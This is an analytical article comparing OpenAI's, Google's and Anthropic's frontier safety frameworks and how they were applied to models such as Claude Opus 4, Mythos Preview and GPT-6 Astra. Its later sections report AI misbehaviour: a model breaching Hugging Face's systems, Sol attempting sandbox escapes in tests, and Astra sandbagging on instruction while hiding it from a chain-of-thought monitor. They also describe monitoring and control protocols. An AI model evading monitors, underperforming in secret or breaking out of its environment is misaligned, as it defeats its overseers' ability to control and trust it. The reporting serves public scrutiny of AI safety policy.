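|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can make a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention" |
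| Cybersecurity | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Develops working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |

The requirements at High depend on the category. A model at High in biology needs strong security for its weights, and safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model at High in cybersecurity needs both of these, plus safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI is concerned that a model that is skilled at hacking and works autonomously could get around its sandboxes and monitors, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk.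 A model at High in AI self-improvement needs only the security controls.

In all three categories, OpenAI's guideline for Critical is to halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards and security controls. At High, most of the danger comes from outside users, so a company can contain much of it by not releasing the model. A Critical model can be dangerous even if it is never released, because someone could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or the model could attack the systems it runs on. Training also involves running the model, often with tools and a network connection, so a check before release would come after months of such exposure.

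Version 2 contains no detailed standard for the Critical level, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it. The update had not appeared by August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. The guideline doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell when a halt should begin or end.

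A company can still release a Critical model once its safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of Astra in September with strengthened protections.

OpenAI has since begun applying some checks during development to models below Critical as well. In August 2026, it made monitoring mandatory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High for cybersecurity, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing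 power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's earlier monitoring was narrower. According to The Next Web, nobody was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities.

### How Google decides that a risk is acceptable

Google describes a five-step process. It identifies the risks, assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and decides whether to accept it. The second step, called the inherent risk assessment, includes a full round of capability tests before the first external release of a new frontier model. Google repeats the full round for a later version only if the model has become materially more capable and the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A small group of trusted testers may get a model before any such assessment if Google's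 internal governance accepts the risk.

For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below it. When a model reaches this threshold, Google analyzes how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which in most cases consists mainly of safeguards. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy, but the framework doesn't commit Google to telling anyone about the change.

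For automated AI research, Google may rely partly on its own experience to judge how much a model helps. Its rate of progress is useful evidence because Google doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. By contrast, an outside group might try harder than Google to get weapons advice out of a model.

Google considers a model acceptable for further development and release if it is below every TCL and CCL. The table shows what happens when a model reaches each kind of threshold.

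| | Tracked Capability Level (TCL) | Critical Capability Level (CCL) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it concerns | Significant but not severe | Severe |
| Alert threshold | None | Slightly below the CCL |
| Before external release | Assessment and internal review of the remaining risk | The same, supported by a safety case |
| Security for the weights | A level Google considers adequate | A recommended level, or another that Google considers adequate |
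| Internal use | Covered for misalignment, if high-risk | Covered for AI research, if high-risk |

Google also periodically assesses the remaining risk from a model at the misalignment TCL. If it finds that using the model internally is too risky, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk work. Google can also accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, even if it has the ability to cause harm.

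The security levels come from a scale by RAND, a research organization, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google recommends three of them:

- Level 2+, for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, builds on RAND's level 2.
- Level 3, for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, may add measures that stop any one person from getting at the weights alone.
- Level 4, for a model that can fully automate the work of Google's AI researchers, may add isolation of the weights and stronger protection for data centers.

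Google doesn't treat these security levels as absolute requirements. It can accept a lower level if its protection matches that of similar models elsewhere. It can also do so if it believes the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, since published weights don't need protection from theft.

An internal deployment is high-risk if it could enable a severe threat, such as when the model builds Google's security infrastructure or automates AI research. Google requires safeguards for these deployments only under its AI research and misalignment thresholds. If a model reached the critical capability level (CCL) for cyberattacks but none of those thresholds, Google could use it internally as long as it secured the weights and applied its ordinary controls on staff. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity would require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use of the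 same model.

Unlike OpenAI's Critical threshold, no Google threshold requires a halt to development. Google can keep developing even a model that could automate the work of all its AI research teams, provided the model's weights are adequately secured. The framework requires deployment safeguards only before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use.

Google leaves the final decision to an "appropriate governance function" that its framework doesn't identify, so outsiders know less about who approves a release at Google than at the other two companies. If a model reaches a CCL and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments where that would help.

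### Anthropic's fixed rules in version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out in advance which safeguards each threshold required. Models operated under ASL-2, the default safeguards, as long as Anthropic could show they were enough. Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, meaning at least four times the effective compute, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

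Anthropic's assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the next threshold. If it could not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed that threshold. Inconclusive tests therefore led to stronger safeguards, whereas at OpenAI they lead to further study or a judgment by the Safety Advisory Group.

The rules for each threshold were as follows:

| If a model could... | then Anthropic had to have... |
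|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | ASL-3 safeguards for both use and security |
| Substantially improve a moderately resourced state's program for such weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined |
| Fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment |
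| Dramatically accelerate AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably another written case |

To meet the ASL-3 standard for use, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would quickly find and close new ways around its safeguards. ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights from most thieves, including terrorist groups and organized criminals, but not from a state that targeted Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected meeting the security standard to take 5–10% of its employees.

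Version 2.2 also specified what Anthropic would do if the safeguards weren't ready. It could first use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers on a dangerous subject or having a weaker model answer instead. If these measures failed, the company would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also pause training any model that was at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harsher steps.

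Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether a model had met the requirements. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

These rules were strict, but Anthropic could change them without changing the threshold. Version 2.2, for example, narrowed ASL-3 security to exclude insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that, for weapons, a widely shared way around the safeguards was a more likely danger than theft. This reasoning may well be right.

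### What version 3 promises and what it only recommends

Version 3 still uses thresholds. For each of the four thresholds in version 3.4, the table lists Anthropic's own plan beside its recommendation for the industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
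| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND's level 4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage with irreversible effects |
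| Automated research | Complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and models with dangerous goals |

The gap between the recommended controls and what Anthropic expects to do itself is widest for the most dangerous capabilities. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. For automated research, the recommended controls should restrain even the chief executive. Anthropic says only that it expects to lead the industry there, and that it can't guarantee the safety of such advanced AI by itself.

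Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets more detailed goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. It has to report whether it meets them, and it will try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it. A missed goal doesn't hold up a model, so the pressure to meet the goals comes from the embarrassment of reporting failure.

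Anthropic brings the evidence together in its Risk Report. The report covers all its publicly available models, and internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Anthropic counts any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research among these internal models. For each threat, the report must describe what the models can do, what safeguards exist and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and discuss any important changes in safeguards since the last report.

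Anthropic's experts draft the report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide how it affects development and release plans. At least 200 employees receive the full text and could object if the public version were misleading.

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers see an almost unredacted report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but can act before receiving them. It hopes that in the future the external review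 will take place before the board's.

### What can still delay an Anthropic model

Version 3.4 contains two commitments to delay development and release. Both apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In simplified form, Anthropic must delay if:

```
the model is highly capable
AND (Anthropic has a clear lead
     OR all close rivals have strong safeguards)
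AND Anthropic has not yet met the required standard
```

The standard Anthropic must meet depends on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it must at least match those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

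Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, and two rivals, one with excellent safeguards and one with almost none, are about to finish their own. Neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its close rivals are safe. If the careless rival dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one before proceeding, so the least careful company can determine whether Anthropic has to wait.

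If a competitor adopts a single, significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so. It doesn't promise to delay a model in the meantime.

Other parts of the policy can still hold up a release. A model that could help make known biological weapons needs safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, so Anthropic would break its stated plan if it released one without them. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant development and release decisions. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic may also pause for reasons the policy doesn't list, and says it would strongly consider doing so to improve safety. Its pause in November 2026 shows that this discretion can matter, but outsiders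 can't count on Anthropic to use it.

When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must analyze the risks and publish its view of them. This requirement is a weaker constraint because it doesn't set a level of risk that would prevent the release.

### When a rival is less careful

All three companies allow for the possibility that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. They consider marginal risk, which is how much one company's model adds to the existing risk. If anyone can already get detailed weapons advice from one unprotected model, a second such model may add little risk.

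The table compares the clauses, including the one in Anthropic's earlier policy.

| Policy | What must have happened | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | A rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it | Adjust the safeguards it requires | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
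| Google, version 3.1 | Similar public models have weaker protection | Treat its own release as adding less risk, or accept lower security | Google judges the result acceptable |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
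| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic's case for going ahead relies on marginal risk | Go ahead despite the high overall risk | Explain the comparison in the Risk Report and get approval from the board and the Trust |

Of the three current frameworks, OpenAI's sets the strictest conditions for lowering safeguards, although they leave considerable room. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 80%. OpenAI could lower its own to 90% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to announce the change, but the main constraint is that it must also judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

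Google treats the safeguards on other models as one factor among several in assessing misuse, and doesn't promise to announce when this factor has changed a decision. It doesn't list the factor for the AI research and misalignment thresholds. Weak safeguards at other companies are a weak reason for Google to relax its own there, since a misaligned model inside Google is dangerous to Google regardless of what others have released. At every threshold, however, Google can consider how well similar models are protected when it decides on security.

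A more general problem with the marginal risk argument is that several companies can use it at once. If two developers have equally dangerous models, each can point to the other's and conclude that its own adds little risk. Both then relax their safeguards, and the total risk is higher than either had assumed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this effect, because two companies cannot each have weaker safeguards than the other. Anthropic's current policy addresses the problem through disclosure, requiring the company to acknowledge significant risk from a model even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

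### The argument over version 3

Anthropic defends version 3 mainly by pointing to competition. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if the most careful one stops while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did.

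Suppose three developers each add a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a given year. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from about 3% to 2%. But if its customers and researchers move to the other two, and each of those now adds 1.6%, the total rises to about 3.2%. A pause could also lower the total further by persuading rivals or governments to slow down. Nobody has measured these effects, so the argument depends on a prediction about how competitors would behave.

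Anthropic also thinks its old lists of controls were too rigid. It has found that it can't specify in detail which tests and safeguards a much more capable model will need, so it now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, because a fixed list can force a company to spend effort on a control that no longer matters and can omit one that does.

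The case against version 3 is that Anthropic withdrew its promise not to build dangerous models without adequate safeguards before it had to face the full consequences of keeping it. Such a promise matters most when keeping it would mean falling behind competitors. In version 3, Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, has not yet arisen. Version 2.2 also already allowed the company to lower its safeguards in response to a dangerous rival, so competition alone doesn't explain why it needed to rewrite the policy.

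The better explanation for the rewrite is that the old clause didn't solve Anthropic's other problems. It applied only when a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, with inadequate safeguards. It didn't cover cases where Anthropic couldn't tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold, or where no single company could achieve the highest safeguards. The old rules called for caution in both cases. Anthropic had to treat an uncertain case as a crossing, and it had promised not to build models for which adequate safeguards didn't exist. Whether the rewrite was justified therefore depends largely on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world safer.

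The rewrite also gives outsiders less reason to rely on the remaining commitments. If Anthropic could replace its central promise when it became hard to keep, it could do the same with the two commitments to delay. The board would have to approve the change and Anthropic would have to publish it, but neither requirement prevents it. OpenAI and Google also reserve the right to revise their frameworks, so their commitments have the same weakness.

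Version 3 improves on the old policy by requiring more disclosure. Risk Reports have to cover some models that the public can't use, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits are worth that risk. Version 2.2 mainly required summaries of whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the corresponding safeguards were in place. Those questions were narrower but easier to check, and the policy specified what had to happen depending on the answers. Readers of a Risk Report have to judge a long argument, sometimes without seeing all the evidence.

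Version 3 gives outsiders a fuller account of the danger but less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of it. Independent reviewers could make the arguments in Risk Reports much easier to trust, but Anthropic has to use them only when a report on a model past the automated research threshold is heavily redacted, or when the Trust requests it.

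## How the thresholds have worked in practice since 2025

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have made several major decisions about models at or near a threshold, often before knowing whether the model had crossed it. The table lists them in order.

| Date | Model and danger | What the company concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, weapons | It had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 | General release with ASL-3 safeguards |
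| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, biology | It had no definitive evidence of High ability | Release with High safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, cyberattacks | The model was too capable for general release, though no threshold applied | Release to selected partners |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class | Safeguards made general release possible | General release, with a weaker model answering some requests |
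| August–September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | It could not rule out Critical, then confirmed it | Partial pause, then broad release with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's models, automated research | Expected progress met the threshold | Disclosure in a securities filing |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. All its earlier models had run under the default ASL-2. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic did not yet know whether Opus 4 could help enough with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to need ASL-3. The company had ruled out the need for anything stricter. If further tests showed that the model was below the ASL-3 threshold, Anthropic might remove or adjust the safeguards.

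Anthropic presented its use of the ASL-3 standard for Opus 4 as a voluntary precaution. But its policy already required that standard for any model it had not found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have released Opus 4 under ASL-2 before determining whether the model was far enough below.

The safeguards were ready in time because Anthropic had started early. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began putting them in place for its next models. Automatic classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic wanted to stop people from extracting long, detailed help with a weapons project, not to block single facts that anyone can look up.

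Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, a thief who had broken in would need 100 hours to copy them, giving the company about four days to notice.

These precautions had fairly minor drawbacks. Anthropic expected the classifiers to add a moderate amount of computing and to block some legitimate questions. In 2025 it said it could remove the safeguards later, but under its 2026 policy it still plans to keep protection at least as strong as ASL-3 against known chemical and biological weapons.

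### OpenAI and biology

OpenAI took a similar approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its users, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) acknowledged that the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used the same wording for cyberattacks in 2026, when it described a model released that February as the first it "treated as" High.

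OpenAI still treats new models as High in biology as a precaution. To make that judgment about Astra, it gave the model four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compared the scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

| Test | Questions | Score that signals High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
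| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests. It passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer. Its score before this adjustment corresponds to 38 right answers out of 60, and counting refusals adds 16. OpenAI counts them because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers, so the adjusted score is an upper bound on its knowledge. The company also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart. It concluded that it should treat Astra as High for now, but that further laboratory studies might change this decision.

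A laboratory study suggests that the first of these precautions may have come before the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Those models date from about the same time as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and the trial comes much closer than a quiz to measuring what OpenAI's High threshold describes.

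The result doesn't show that the companies were wrong to act. It came out in February 2026, nine months after Opus 4, and either company would have had to hold back its model to wait for it. A trial of this size can also miss a real effect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed at a hard task without help and AI doubles that to 10%. Two groups of about 76 people each would then produce roughly four and eight successes, and chance alone often produces a gap that small.

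The trial also provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested a pre-release version of Astra and recorded its highest score yet on a virology test, 57.8%. On two other biology tests, Astra did about as well as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or somewhat worse. These scores don't measure what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory.

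### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

No threshold required Anthropic's most restrictive release decision of the period. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave access to a few organizations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use the model only for cybersecurity. They could then find and fix flaws that attackers with a similar model would otherwise exploit.

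Anthropic states in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic found that the catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy does cover was low, and that the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if everyone could use the model. The policy would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos Preview to the public once it had published its risk analysis.

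Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, one reading was that the policy had failed to hold back the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic might only have meant that the model posed a specific kind of danger that the policy doesn't address. Both readings can be true, because the policy didn't hold the model back and has no rule for the danger that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic used its own judgment instead, which worked in this case, but outsiders have no rule to rely on for future releases.

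The restriction also applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Early training results had pointed to very strong abilities, so Anthropic had reviewed the model's alignment for 24 hours beforehand to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review before widespread internal use. In its separate assessment of misalignment risk, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding, generating data and other autonomous tasks. It rated the risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, and acknowledged that internal use had revealed problems in its safety processes.

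When Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, its policy requires it to publish a discussion of how the model changes its latest Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic did not do this when the policy required it. The argument depends on when the model counted as publicly deployed. If the argument is correct, Anthropic fell short of its policy on disclosure for the same model on which it did more than the policy required on access.

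Nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the general release on 9 June of Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's earlier policy had listed such rerouting as a temporary substitute for missing ASL-3 safeguards. The delay gave Anthropic time to work on safeguards. It had said in April that it would learn from Mythos Preview while developing them for its next generally available models.

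### OpenAI's Astra decision

OpenAI did have a threshold for cyberattacks when it faced a similar problem in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its model Astra, and it announced this the next day. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

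An unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra had also recently breached systems belonging to Hugging Face, so it is difficult to tell how much of the delay that followed was due to the threshold. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and attributed this pause to the incident. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with a significant number of Astra and cyber research projects. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

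OpenAI described its pause in training as "pacing", a word from a public letter that called for countries to coordinate the speed of AI development (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for such coordination between companies and countries. OpenAI's pause did not depend on any other company doing the same.

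On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. Its first piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, which weakens this evidence. OpenAI found that in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws in its attacks.

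OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack widely used, well-protected software in a laboratory. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

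Outside testing produced more mixed evidence. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". To its credit, OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation of this phrase. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many", and cited Irregular's results. But the label was less of a burden by the time OpenAI made this choice, because it had already strengthened its safeguards and was two days from releasing the model.

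### What the public received

OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Ordinary users got a version that refuses most advanced cyber work. OpenAI limited the strongest functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. When OpenAI tested whether Astra would write a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to check how serious a flaw is, the standard version completed 2.4% of the tasks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%.

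Restricting access in this way also keeps useful tools from people who protect computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged this drawback. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the same abilities would help attackers if the company released them without appropriate safeguards.

The new safeguards were stronger than the old ones. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. Additional classifiers and monitors are meant to catch what the model lets through. OpenAI also hired four private organizations to attack the complete system, and none found a way around the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. In tests designed to tempt a model to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving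 its assigned task, Sol tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned that the absence of failures in such tests doesn't prove that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because it may detect that it is being tested.

At the same time, one of the main safeguards became less dependable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well models can control this reasoning when instructed to. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of cases and Sol in 48%.

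OpenAI then told both Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform. Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI did not find that it hides its abilities on its own initiative. Still, a capability threshold relies on tests, and a low score means less if the model could have faked it. The problem is most serious where OpenAI rated Astra below a threshold, as it did for Critical in biology and High in AI self-improvement, because those ratings were based partly on low scores.

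Astra and Mythos Preview could both find and exploit unknown flaws in major software, but Astra's release was in one respect less restrictive. OpenAI released Astra broadly within four weeks of its first warning, despite having a formal threshold, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public without one. OpenAI had five more months to develop safeguards and also restricted the most dangerous functions, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But it shows that a threshold doesn't by itself make a release more cautious. A company's decision depends at least as much on which safeguards it has ready and how far it trusts them.

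### Did OpenAI follow version 2?

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. With Astra, it paused only the activities that fell short of its new requirements.

Whether that satisfied the guideline depends on what those requirements were. If they amounted to the Critical standard, OpenAI had specified it almost immediately and could continue any work that met it. If they were only interim measures, all development of Astra should have stopped until the standard existed. OpenAI has not published a document called the Critical standard, so outsiders cannot tell which they were.

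The date the guideline took effect is also unclear. Version 2 calls for "extreme caution" with models that have reached Critical or that OpenAI expects to reach it, but it doesn't specify what to do when OpenAI merely cannot rule out Critical. On the narrowest reading, Astra reached Critical on 1 September, when the new safeguards were already in place and there was nothing left to halt. OpenAI did more than that reading required by tightening its controls when it could not rule out Critical, but it also decided for itself which parts of the guideline applied in that case.

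OpenAI had expected, but not promised, to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, and it did not do so in time. It announced the rewrite on 18 August, two weeks before it labelled Astra Critical, and released the model under the old version. The Frontier Governance Framework from May 2026 was not that update, because OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

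No successor seems to have appeared by mid-November. The newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page on 10 November included GPT-6 Cyber (a model for security work) and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, but no successor. The GPT-6.2 system card, a week later, still used the old categories.

A company that writes a standard after seeing the model can fit the standard to the model. But a detailed standard written in April 2025 would have lacked what OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 about isolating and monitoring models during training. OpenAI could have avoided much of the problem by publishing a short standard in advance and leaving room for later additions. That standard could have set, for example, the minimum level of isolation for any further training and the evidence needed to restart a paused run.

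The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (August 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which carries out the framework, among existing teams. OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team and said that research leaders for all three Tracked Categories reported to its head of safety. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. Either way, OpenAI was reorganizing the work at about the time it faced its first Critical model.

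### Acting before the evidence is in

With Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra, the developer treated uncertainty about the model's risks as a reason to take precautions. This is sensible when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. Nobody can take back a weapon design after a user has downloaded it. If Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic wasted some computing power and annoyed some legitimate users, but it could switch off the classifiers at any time. Astra's precautions were more disruptive, but OpenAI could restart the paused training runs and can widen defenders' access later.

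The rule becomes harder to apply as the tests become too easy for new models. OpenAI has retired the two automated tests it had used to assess High ability in cybersecurity because recent models score too well on them. A test that every new model passes cannot show that a model is safely below the threshold, so a cautious company has to treat every new model as above it. This does little harm at the lower thresholds, where safeguards exist and companies can apply them to all their strongest models. At a threshold that calls for a halt, the same reasoning would stop development whenever the tests became too easy.

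A company can also act on an uncertain risk only if it has measures it can take. Anthropic had spent months preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before Opus 4, so it could turn them on without knowing whether they were necessary. OpenAI had no finished Critical standard for Astra, so it had to work out its response while parts of Astra's training were on hold.

### The automated research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded with some difficulty that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk on 10 February, because it had promised at the launch of the previous model, Opus 4.5, to do so for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The policy at the time would have required a similar argument about misalignment if the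 model had crossed the threshold, so Anthropic took much of the precaution without declaring a crossing.

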